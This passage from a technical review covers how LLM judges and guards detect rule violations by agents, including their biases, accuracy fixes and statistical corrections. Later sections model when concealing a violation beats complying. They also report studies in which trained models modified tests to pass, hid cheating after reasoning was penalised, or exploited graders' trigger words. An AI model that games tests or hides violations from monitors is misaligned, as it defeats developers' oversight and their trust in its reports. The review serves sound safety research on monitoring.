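But judges don't always favour longer text. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), a judge compared pairs of written reasoning, and the longer one won only 112 of 247 consensus verdicts (45%). This is weaker evidence than a padding test because the two pieces also differed in quality, so the shorter ones may have won by being better, even if the judge slightly preferred length.

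### Swapping the order of two runs

To detect an order effect, a researcher has the judge compare the same two runs twice, swapping their order the second time. If the verdict doesn't depend on order, the judge will pick the same run both times. If the judge picks whichever run comes first both times, it has chosen a different run each time, so the order determined the verdict.

KC's results show why averages can hide this. On 100 English pairs, the judge named the same winner in both orders 63 times. If there were no ties, order changed the winner in the other 37, and the published figures imply that the judge chose the first answer in 22 of these and the second in 15. Most of these reversals cancelled out in the average, so the correct answer's win rate was only seven points higher when it came first.

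The effect of answer order varies widely. In the audit by Yang, Hou and Yang, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B but only 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts by the MiniMax models. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which tested judges on longer texts, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset.

Judges can also favour the second position. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of summaries in both orders and counted the cases in which a judge's choice depended on the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in 794 cases and whichever came first in one.

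There is less evidence on order effects in agent runs, but it is more reassuring. *AgentLens* (2026) used a judge to compare coding agents side by side. When it compared Claude Opus with Haiku, swapping the order did not change which agent any of the five measures favoured. But these were aggregate results, which can hide reversals on individual tasks, as KC's figures show. The researchers had also turned off Haiku's extended reasoning to widen the gap in quality, which made the order less likely to change the overall winner.

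Judges that score each run separately avoid the order effect, and other irrelevant features may also influence them less. Xu cites work by Tripathi and colleagues (2025) in which such features changed about 35% of preferences between two outputs, but only 9% of scores for single outputs.

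## Changes to the judge that have been tested

Researchers have had judges score runs separately. They have also varied the number of rules a judge checks at once, the wording of its prompt, the number of votes and the model itself. Another approach corrects the reported violation rate without changing the judge. Several of these changes helped one judge and hurt another, so developers need to test them on the judge they plan to use.

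### One rule per call or several

A judge that checks several rules in one call reads the transcript only once, which saves money. Peng and colleagues measured the resulting loss of accuracy, using six judge models and a fixed fifth of RuVerBench. For four of the judges, the table shows how many points balanced accuracy on coding runs changed when they checked several rules per call instead of one.

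| Requirements per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| Three | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| Four | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| Five | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

All six judges scored lower when given four or five requirements per call, often by more than 10 points. GLM-5.1 scored about 81 on the full set of coding pairs, so a loss of 35 points would leave it no better than guessing.

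Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to the difficulty of making several decisions about evidence scattered through a long transcript. Formatting errors may also have contributed, because a batched answer has a more complicated format and the researchers assigned random labels to any answer their software couldn't read.

The individual figures are imprecise because the sample is small. Of about 170 coding pairs, about 18 concern planning, and perhaps three of those are unmet requirements. One changed verdict among those three would move the overall score by about four points. That could explain small differences, but not losses of 20 or 30 points.

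Batching did much less harm on research reports, where it changed scores by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. The reports average 7,000 tokens, compared with 49,000 for the coding runs. For long transcripts, checking one rule per call is safer but expensive. Checking 20 rules this way on a 49,000-token run means processing nearly a million tokens, although providers often charge less for repeated text.

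### Strict prompts, lenient prompts and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tried two additions to the standard prompt. In the strict version, they told the judge to pass a requirement only if the agent had explicitly and completely met it. In the lenient version, they told it to accept equivalent behaviour in a different form or order. In a separate test, they had each judge vote several times on the same requirement and used the majority verdict. The table shows the changes in score on coding runs, with judges listed from highest to lowest score on the full coding set.

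| Judge | Lenient prompt | Strict prompt | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −2.5 | −9.2 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.1 | −1.0 | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.1 | −4.6 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −5.6 | +8.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −5.2 | +11.8 | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

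The lenient prompt made five of the six judges less reliable. The strict prompt improved the three weakest judges and made the three strongest worse. This may be because weaker judges accept partial evidence more readily, which a strict prompt would correct, while judges that are already careful start failing runs that met a requirement only implicitly.

Strict prompts could be especially likely to cause false flags on conditional rules, such as a rule that an agent must ask for confirmation before changing a booking. An agent that never changes a booking has no need to ask, but a strict judge might still flag it because the transcript contains no explicit evidence that it asked.

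Most of the gain from voting came within three to five votes. If a judge is right about a requirement with probability p on each call, and the calls are independent, the majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A judge that is right 80% of the time improves to 90% with three votes and 94% with five. But a judge that is right only 40% of the time falls to 35% with three votes and 32% with five.

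GPT-OSS-120B did worse with nine votes than with one because the majority overrode its occasional correct votes. Over nine calls, it was usually right on about 80% of the coding requirements. On the rest, a single vote was right about a tenth of the time, but the majority was always wrong.

### Several models instead of one

Different models may make different mistakes, so combining their judgments could correct errors that asking one model repeatedly can't. The largest test of this is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), which covers 16 judges and 2,904 coding trajectories. A model inserted failures, such as exposed passwords, unauthorised deletions and ignored instructions, into real coding sessions. Each judge was told which type of failure to look for, but not what the model had inserted or where, and rated the severity from 1 to 10.

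The reference scores came from a pipeline of several models that had information about the inserted failure. Apollo's researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their own judgment in 99 of 100 cases. The results still mainly measure agreement with other models, so a judge that shares the pipeline's biases will look more accurate than it is.

The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean it put the trajectories in exactly the same order. Adding GPT-5.5 raised the correlation to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro as well raised it to 0.92. The average error fell from 0.90 points on the severity scale for GPT-5.5 alone to 0.82 for the best group of three. Apollo chose these groups using the same data on which it scored them, so these modest gains may be slightly overestimated.

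Asking the same judge again helped less than combining different judges. Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too lenient. Models from the same company also tend to share errors. If two judges' errors have the same spread and a correlation of r, averaging their scores multiplies the spread by √((1 + r)/2). Apollo Research found correlations of up to 0.78 between Claude models. At 0.78, averaging two judges reduces the spread by only about 6%, compared with 29% if their errors were independent. The best groups of judges all combined models from different companies.

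Instruction-following failures were the hardest type for most judges and the closest to breaches of a written rule. In one example, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 rated it 7, and Opus 4.8 rated it 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but rated it 2, partly because the fix was correct and the pipeline had run without errors. A developer who reviews runs rated 7 or above would have seen this one with GPT-5.5 as the judge, but not with either Claude model.

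Combining models does not always help. In tool-calling tests by Verma and colleagues, a jury of all six judges scored 79.5 on the hard requests without seeing the correct plan, while the best single judge scored 79.8. The prompt made full marks the default, which probably made the judges' errors too similar to cancel out.

When judges give yes-or-no verdicts, the voting rule also matters. Suppose three judges each catch 60% of violations and wrongly flag 10% of compliant runs, with independent errors. If at least two must agree, the group catches 65% of violations and wrongly flags 3% of compliant runs. If one flag is enough, it catches 94% but wrongly flags 27%. The strongest judges' errors on RuVerBench overlap little, which suggests that combining these judges could work well, but Peng and colleagues tested only repeated votes by a single model.

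### Reasoning and scoring instructions

Extended reasoning made almost no difference in Verma and colleagues' tests. QwQ-32B judged the same plans with and without it, and its score changed by at most 0.3 points in any of 24 comparisons. Changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed the scores of two other judges by at most 0.6 points.

Apollo Research found that extended reasoning mainly helped small judges. It raised their rank correlations by 0.06 to 0.09, compared with 0.012 for Opus 4.8.

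Both tests may understate the value of extended reasoning. Apollo's prompt required a detailed written rationale, and judges typically wrote more than half of their answer before giving a score, so a judge with extended reasoning switched off could still work through the case before scoring it. Verma and colleagues tested judges on short plans, and extended reasoning may help more with longer material. In *Classifier Context Rot*, which used much longer transcripts, Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning was far better at finding a buried attack than a judge without it.

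The scoring instructions mattered more. Verma and colleagues compared a free-form prompt with a structured one that had separate criteria for each of the four marks. When the judge could see the correct plan, the structured prompt raised Qwen3-32B's scores as a judge by 4.8 to 6.5 points on plans written by Llama-3.3-70B. But when QwQ-32B judged plans by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, and the structured prompt did slightly worse than the free-form one on hard requests.

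Another test had judges without the correct plan start from half marks instead of full marks. On hard requests, this improved scores by at most one point for plans from the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. Starting from full marks hides more mistakes when the agent makes more of them. The gain doesn't prove that judges detected more mistakes, because a half mark is never more than half a mark from the program's score.

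### Training a specialised judge

Yang and colleagues, who built COMPLIBENCH, trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,400 airline examples from their pipeline, with reasoning written by GPT-5. They tested it on new airline dialogues and on dialogues from two industries not covered by the training examples. Each cell gives the share of violating turns the judge flagged, followed by the share of dialogues in which it judged every turn correctly.

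| Judge | Airline | Healthcare | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 28%, 1% | 26%, 2% | 32%, 2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on airline dialogues | 89%, 51% | 89%, 46% | 87%, 39% |
| GPT-5 | 81%, 47% | 78%, 28% | 84%, 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91%, 49% | 95%, 57% | 95%, 51% |

The trained judge beat GPT-5 on both measures in all three industries, although GPT-5 did better on compliant turns. Most of what the trained judge learned carried over to healthcare and insurance. But the same pipeline produced all three sets of dialogues, planting violations in the same way and using the same conventions for naming the rule that applies. GPT-5's most common error was naming the wrong rule, so learning these conventions could explain part of the trained judge's advantage. These results don't show how well the trained judge would do on violations that agents commit on their own.

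Training a model to judge general text quality seems to help much less. Yang and colleagues tested nine existing reward models, which developers train to score a model's answers. The best scores were about 60% on compliant turns and 50% on violating ones, which is close to guessing. In Verma and colleagues' tests, Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade text, scored lower than an evaluator that gives every plan full marks.

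Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, trained a guard, a judge that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The guard receives the user's request, the call, the rules and the current state of the database. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model wrote requests meant to make an agent break a rule. The researchers ran the agent's calls in a simulated environment, labelled them, and trained the guard on equal numbers of violating and compliant calls.

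The table compares the guard, built on Qwen3-14B, before and after training.

| Test | Violating cases let through | Compliant cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios, familiar types | 19.6% → 8.2% | 3.6% → 7.5% |
| New types of scenario, same rule templates | 17.1% → 7.9% | 2.0% → 5.9% |
| Calls with simulated tool responses | 20.0% → 2.2% | up about 13 points |
| PolicyGuardBench, web agents | 9.9% → 9.9% | 9.0% → 8.6% |
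| VIOLA, groups of agents | 27.1% → 18.8% | 61.1% → 66.7% |

On most of these tests, the trained guard let fewer violations through but blocked more compliant cases. Its high rate of wrongful blocks on VIOLA is based on only 18 compliant trajectories, of which it blocked 12. Each trajectory contains about 15 calls and counts as blocked if the guard raises a false alarm on any of them. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 7% per call would produce this result.

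Training mainly taught the guard to block violations that it had previously only flagged, and did little to improve its ability to detect them. The guard can respond to a call in five ways, from letting it pass to blocking it, and in the main tests only a block stops the call. On new scenarios of familiar types, the untrained guard already flagged 96.7% of violating calls, meaning that it requested verification, requested a change or blocked the call. After training, it flagged 96.8%, while false flags on compliant calls fell from 6.6% to 5.3%. Blocking every call that the untrained guard flags would not give a developer the same result. When every flag counted as a block for both versions, the trained guard still let fewer violations through and blocked fewer compliant cases.

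Shang and colleagues kept only test cases that a program could label, so an exact check could enforce every rule they tested. They did not compare the guard with such checks. Because they tested no rules that need interpretation, their results don't show whether training helps with those rules, which are the ones a developer most needs a judge for.

### Splitting the rule document

Before a judge can check one rule at a time, someone has to turn the rule document into a list. Giving a judge the whole document did not reliably help in Im's tests on τ²-bench. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience*, uses a language model to make the list. It extracts only rules that the agent's instructions and tool descriptions state explicitly, and sorts them into four kinds:

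- what the agent may say, such as no subjective comments
- the order of steps, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account
- sequences of tool calls that the instructions forbid
- the values that each tool accepts

For one airline run, this produced 68 rules of the first kind and 36 of the second. AgentPex also predicts the series of tool calls the task should need. A judge then scores the run against each list. Evaluating a run takes about nine model calls and costs about two cents.

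The evidence for its accuracy is limited. Human reviewers checked 13 of its flags for the first kind of rule and found no false ones, but with a sample this small, its true precision could be as low as about 75%. They checked only two runs that it had passed, too few to estimate recall. Nine of ten extracted rules fully matched the instructions. The tenth omitted the condition under which it applies, which could cause a judge to flag runs the rule doesn't cover.

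AgentPex can also penalise an agent for breaking a rule that nobody wrote. In one run, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but AgentPex marked it down for not looking up the reservations again afterwards, a step that came from the predicted plan and not from an extracted rule. AgentPex can also count the same mistake twice if the model puts similar rules in two lists. Because a judge checks a whole list in one call, it may have to consider dozens of rules at once, and Peng and colleagues saw large losses with only four or five.

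Many of the violations that AgentPex reported can be detected without a judge. Of the 723 it reported in 140 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 449 were messages that contained both text to the customer and a tool call, which a program can detect. Programs can also check the types of arguments and find forbidden sequences of calls. A judge is still necessary to decide whether a comment is subjective, or whether a customer's vague reply counts as a yes. *Willful Disobedience* recommends dividing the rules between programs and a judge in this way, but does not test how much it would improve accuracy.

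### Correcting the reported violation rate

The earlier example of 1,000 runs used a judge's known error rates to correct the violation rate it reported. That method is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of a judge's flags. Some come from violating runs, in proportion to recall, and the rest come from compliant runs, in proportion to the false-alarm rate. Specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, so:

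flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 4% of runs, with a recall of 20% and a specificity of 98%. The true violation rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.20 + 0.98 − 1), or about 11%. In 1,000 runs, that means about 111 violations, of which the judge catches 22 and misses 89. It also flags 18 compliant runs. The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong, so it can't fix a training reward that depends on the verdict for each run.

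A small error in the assumed specificity matters more when the judge is worse. If the specificity in this example were 97% instead of 98%, the true rate would be about 6%, and at 99% it would be about 16%. Evaluators have to estimate recall and specificity from human-labelled runs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. With 100 labelled violations and 100 labelled compliant runs, the interval for the true rate in this example runs from zero to about 24%, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other runs.

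More labels, particularly for compliant runs, would narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty here comes from the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how many more examples of each kind to collect.

The correction doesn't work if the judge never flags anything. Zhang and colleagues' pass-or-fail check for their coffee-ordering system missed every confirmed defect in one batch, and they point out that the formula then gives a rate of zero or less. They also calculate that a flagged rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56%. But this range is only illustrative, because they had to assume the specificity and their recall figure counts recurring patterns instead of individual conversations.

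Comparing two agents is even riskier, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two models' answers to exam questions. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, recall plus specificity minus 1, the formula's denominator, was 0.38 for one model and only 0.09 for the other. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Evaluators comparing two agents should therefore label some runs from each.

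## How an imperfect judge shapes an agent trained on its verdicts

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts learns from the judge's errors as well as its correct decisions. These errors may only slow the training, or they may teach the agent to break rules, depending partly on whether the agent's behaviour can affect how often the judge errs.

### How training uses a verdict

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training software then adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

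advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes runs with a positive advantage more likely and runs with a negative advantage less likely. If every run in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times. Completing the task earns 1 point, breaking a rule adds 0.5, and a flag from the judge subtracts 1. Two runs complete the task within the rules and get 1 each. The third does the same, but the judge wrongly flags it, so it gets 0. The fourth completes the task, breaks the rule without being caught, and gets 1.5. The advantages (each reward minus the group mean, divided by the standard deviation) are 0.23, 0.23, −1.61 and 1.15, so this update reinforces the violation most and discourages the compliant run that was wrongly flagged.

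One such update changes little, so over thousands of updates the average reward for each kind of behaviour matters more than any single verdict. Mishra and colleagues, who used GRPO to train some of their auditors, note that GRPO tends to concentrate on the most rewarding runs.

### When breaking a rule pays

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how large the penalty has to be. The agent's reward is its task score, minus a penalty L if the judge flags the run. Breaking the rule adds g to the task score, perhaps because the agent skips a slow check. The judge flags open violations with probability d and compliant runs with probability f.

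If a judge flags a fraction d of open violations and a fraction f of compliant runs, and each flag carries a penalty L, an agent that complies loses Lf on average because of false alarms. An agent that openly violates a rule gains g but loses Ld on average, so it scores higher than a compliant agent whenever g is greater than L(d − f). Raising the false-alarm rate therefore weakens deterrence as much as lowering the detection rate by the same amount. If g is 0.5, d is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the penalty has to exceed 0.71 to deter open violations. Lowering d to 0.7 or raising f to 0.2 would increase that to 0.83.

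High recall doesn't help much if the judge also flags most compliant runs. For the flight-booking judge, which has 90% recall and a 73% false-alarm rate, the penalty would have to exceed 2.9. If a judge caught only 30% of violations but never raised a false alarm, a penalty of 1.7 would be enough.

Now suppose the agent can also conceal a violation. Concealment lowers the chance of a flag to e, but the agent loses c in effort or task score. The table uses L = 1, c = 0.05 and e = 0.3, with the other values as before.

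| Agent's choice | Average reward, relative to the task score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −Lf | −0.10 |
| Violate openly | g − Ld | −0.30 |
| Violate and conceal | g − c − Le | +0.15 |

The penalty makes open violations worse than compliance, but concealment is better than both. Compliance is the best choice only if the penalty L exceeds (g − c)/(e − f), or 2.25. For any penalty between 0.1 and 2.25, concealment is best, so a developer who introduces a moderate penalty may replace open violations with hidden ones.

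Catching more open violations would not change this, because d doesn't appear in the comparison between compliance and concealment. With a penalty of 1, the judge would have to flag more than 55% of concealed violations to change it. A test set of ordinary violations measures d but provides little information about e.

If e equals f, the judge flags concealed violations and compliant runs equally often, so no penalty can make compliance the better choice. If e is below f, a larger penalty makes concealment more attractive. e could fall below f if the judge often flags something harmless in compliant runs.

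### Random and systematic errors

Researchers have studied the effect of grading errors mainly in mathematics and programming, where a correct answer is easier to define than compliance with a rule document. Accepting an incorrect answer corresponds to missing a violation, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is good or bad. The model can't learn to cause or avoid such errors, so they bring the average rewards for good and bad answers closer together without favouring any particular kind of bad answer. In a mathematical analysis of GRPO, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found that the direction of learning depends on the share of good answers accepted minus the share of bad ones accepted, the counterpart of d − f. The model improves if this difference is positive, drifts if it is zero, and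 comes to produce mostly bad answers if it is negative. When the difference is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

That analysis assumes that the verdict is the whole reward. When breaking a rule also raises the task score, random errors can reverse the direction of learning at much lower error rates. In the illustration with a penalty of 1, open violations earn more reward than compliance once d − f falls below 0.5.

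Random errors can also lower the trained model's final performance. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and random errors weaken the reward signal that pushes against this penalty, so the model changes less. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) showed this mathematically and tested it by adding random errors to the grading of school mathematics problems. A small model reached 74% accuracy with correct grading, but 69% when the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones.

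An agent can learn to cause a judge's systematic errors, because those errors depend on what the agent's answer contains. Suppose a judge misses 20% of violations. If the misses are random, every violation has an 80% chance of being caught. If the judge instead always misses one kind of violation and always catches the rest, its recall is still 80%, but the agent can commit the missed kind without being penalized.

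In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built errors into a grader for arithmetic problems. In one test, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to its normal working, and its accuracy stopped improving early but did not collapse.

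The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the triggering behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to occur with right or wrong answers. The grader's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the grader accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether too high or too low. When Egashira and colleagues had it accept close answers on only one side of the right one, the grader made fewer errors at the start but training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

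Systematic rejections did less damage. When the grader rejected every answer in English, it initially failed almost every correct answer, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

### Why a judge's accuracy can change during training

A judge's recall is an average over the violations the agent commits, so it can fall even if the judge stays the same. For example, if a judge catches 80% of open violations and 30% of concealed ones, its overall recall is 75% when one violation in ten is concealed, but 35% if training raises that share to nine in ten. The agent might also commit fewer violations overall. The number of flags would then fall by a larger percentage than the number of violations, which could make the training look more successful than it was.

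*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors and concludes that a grader's accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how reliable it remains during training. It cites a test in which a grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. That test compared different models rather than following one through training, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly.

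Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They found no training studies of graders that check agents' work over many steps. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical. The general mechanism should apply to agents too, but these studies can't show how quickly an agent would find a judge's weak points.

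### Rewards that leave something out

Even a judge that never makes a mistake can produce a poor reward if it checks only some of the rules. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, describes the true goal as the sum of the training reward and a missing part. An agent that is optimal for the training reward falls short of the true goal if, in some situation it actually reaches, an action meets two conditions:

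- It is also optimal for the training reward.
- It does better on the missing part than the agent's usual behaviour.

The same pattern appears in the near-misses described earlier, in which an airline agent skips a required check but the customer happens to qualify. A reward based only on the final booking gives the agent no reason to make the check.

The proof assumes that the agent maximises a total in which later rewards count for less, and that its possible situations and actions satisfy some continuity conditions. Those conditions hold for a language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit. The proof also makes a much stronger assumption, that training finds behaviour that is exactly optimal for the training reward. The result is also modest, because it already assumes that the agent does worse than it could on the missing part. It doesn't predict that training will make an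 agent skip the check.

Xu also proves that when two actions are tied for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch the optimal choice from one to the other. In the illustration, concealment and compliance tie at a penalty of 2.25, with concealment best just below that value and compliance best just above it. But near a tie the rewards are almost equal, so real training would probably shift the agent's behaviour slowly.

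Xu uses this theory to explain an experiment in which a model learned to hide its cheating after researchers penalised suspicious reasoning. Xu acknowledges that the size of the change in reward from this penalty is unknown, so the experiment doesn't directly test a theorem about small changes. The illustration also shows that a moderate penalty can cause the same switch.

Entropy regularisation, which rewards varied behaviour, removes the sudden jumps but sometimes leads the agent to choose actions with lower rewards. It also doesn't make up for whatever the reward left out.

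### Correcting rewards for known errors

If developers know how often a grader is wrong, they can adjust the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues measure the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, a, and the share of good answers that it rejects, b. They then replace each reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with:

corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

For the judge in the illustration, a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, so the reward for a pass becomes 1.14 and the reward for a flag becomes −0.29. Compliant runs then average 1 and open violations average 0, as they would with a perfect judge. Individual rewards are still wrong, but the errors cancel out over many runs. The Rogan–Gladen correction for violation rates uses the same arithmetic.

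Standard GRPO would undo this adjustment when it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use a version of GRPO without the division or estimate what the standard deviation would have been without grading errors. With existing models as graders, the correction raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

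The correction strengthens the reward signal but doesn't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. In the illustration, correcting only the judge's part of the reward has the same effect as raising the penalty from 1 to 1.43. That is still below 2.25, so concealment remains the agent's best choice.

The correction also requires the error rates to stay accurate. El Mansouri and colleagues measured them once, before training, on a set in which they had deliberately made half of the correct answers wrong. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, and they may change as it learns. With the correction above, a concealed violation would receive an average reward of 0.71, much closer to the reward for compliance than to the reward for an open violation.

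Measuring the rates again after the agent had switched to concealment would restore the average of 0, but the rewards would vary much more, at 1.5 for a pass and −3.5 for a flag. The new measurement would also need human labels or exact checks for runs that the judge had passed, since most of the concealed violations are in those runs. If e fell to f or below, the formula would fail because its denominator would be zero or negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested this kind of correction against errors that a model can learn to exploit.

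### What the simple model leaves out

The illustration shows which choice brings the highest reward, but the agent may never try that choice. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the sampled runs, and in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a behaviour with zero initial probability never emerges. If the agent never tried concealment, a penalty of 1 would be enough to favour compliance.

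Rare behaviour can still appear in a large training run. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 in total. A behaviour with a one-in-100,000 chance per answer would appear in about 72% of training runs of that size, though one or two examples might not be enough to establish the behaviour.

The model also doesn't describe what the agent learns in general. An agent that stops breaking a rule may have learned either to follow it or to avoid whatever the judge flags. Both earn the same reward whenever the judge is right, so the reward can't show which one the agent learned. The difference could appear when the judge makes a mistake or no judge is checking.

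A very large penalty may also lead the agent to stop acting. Suppose completing the task earns 1 point, while refusing it earns nothing and never triggers a flag. In the illustration, compliance is then the best choice only for penalties between 2.25 and 10. Above 10, a compliant agent loses more points to false alarms, on average, than it earns from the task.

With the flight-booking judge's error rates, no penalty would make compliance the agent's best choice, even if the agent could not conceal anything. With a penalty below about 1.7, the agent would do best by breaking the rule openly, and with a higher one, by refusing the task.

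## What happened in training runs that used graders

Because a judge's recall can fall during training, a drop in flags doesn't prove that the agent has improved. Suppose a judge with no false alarms flags 40 of an agent's 1,000 runs before training and 10 of 1,000 afterwards. Violations may have fallen from 50 to about 12 while recall stayed at 80%, or the agent may still commit 50 while recall has fallen to 20%. To tell which happened, researchers need a second check that isn't part of the reward and can establish what the agent did.

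The effect of training also depends on what the grader reads. A grader that reads only tool calls and results bases the reward on what the agent did, although it may misinterpret the record. If it also reads the agent's written reasoning, the reward depends partly on how the agent describes its plans, and training can change those descriptions without changing the agent's actions.

### An auditor that learned to trigger false flags

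The clearest example of judge exploitation is in the flight-booking study by Mishra and colleagues. They trained the auditor, not the booking agent, and rewarded it when the agent appeared to break a rule. The judge read the conversation and the evidence from the tools, but not the auditor's or agent's private reasoning.

During GRPO training of the auditor, the judge's count of confirmation-rule violations rose from 133 to 302 across checkpoints (saved versions of the model). An exact check for holds, bookings, cancellations or changes that the agent made without an explicit yes from the customer confirmed none of these violations. The check might have missed a few subtle cases, but it could hardly have missed hundreds, because the agent rarely changed a booking.

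The weights in the reward may have encouraged this. In the final version, the first violation of a critical rule in a conversation was worth 4 points, the second was worth 2, and later ones were worth nothing. Failing to mention an upgrade was worth 0.5. The confirmation rule was critical, but the judge's flags on it were its least reliable, and none of those in the human validation were correct. Before the software rescaled the scores, a first false flag on this rule was worth eight times as much as a first real violation of the upgrade rule.

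Mishra and colleagues also trained an auditor with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes the best- and worst-scoring runs in each group and trains the model to favour the best. The DPO auditor showed no similar rise in false flags. DPO ignores the size of the gap between two scores, which may limit the influence of a large false reward, but a false flag can still decide which run ranks first. This is weak evidence that DPO is safer, because the researchers compared one checkpoint per method and did not repeat the training with different random seeds.

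The GRPO auditor also became better at getting the agent to break rules. According to exact checks, it got the agent to break 55% of the 20 rules at least once, compared with 35% for a larger, untrained auditor. But the original graders, which included the judge, greatly overstated the number of violations. They counted 1,176 per 100 conversations for the final GRPO auditor, while exact checks on another GRPO checkpoint counted 144. The exact checks may account for some of this gap by missing violations, because they used simple text searches for rules such as the one about mentioning upgrades.

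The auditor in this experiment received more reward when the judge reported more violations, so the experiment does not show an agent hiding its own violations. An agent trained on the same judge would receive more reward when the judge reported fewer violations, and false flags might encourage refusals instead.

### Graders that check actions and results

Better grading can reduce the misbehaviour itself. In a 2025 paper that Xu summarises, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini models on programming tasks with two different graders. The weak grader checked only whether the code passed its tests. The model trained with it learned to modify the tests, and its rate of attempted cheating reached nearly 80%. The strong grader also penalised tampering with the tests, and the model trained with it did not learn to cheat.

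Both graders responded to the model's code and actions, not its written reasoning. The researchers separately counted cheating attempts. Their count is good evidence of improvement for the kinds of tampering they could count, but any kind that both the count and the strong grader missed could have gone undetected.

Elkoussy and Perez went further and used exact checks as most of the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to follow procedures using simple arithmetic tools. In a typical procedure, the agent obtains a list of numbers, sends the even ones to one tool and the odd ones to another, and combines the results with a third. The reward had three parts:

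- Half came from compliance, which is 1 minus the weight of the broken constraints divided by the weight of all constraints.
- A quarter came from the correctness of the final answer.
- A quarter came from how closely the tool calls matched a reference run. One unnecessary call would lower this part from 1 to about 0.37.

The grader read the tool calls and the answer but not the written reasoning. The researchers then tested the model on tasks they had kept out of training:

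| Test tasks | Compliance, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar procedures, new values | 0.56 → 0.85 | 4.8% → 67.5% |
| Familiar procedures with extra steps | 0.62 → 0.77 | 12.0% → 46.0% |
| New procedures | 0.63 → 0.80 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Familiar procedures, new tool names | 0.65 → 0.77 | 23.1% → 61.5% |
| Full benchmark, with longer tasks | 0.56 → 0.78 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

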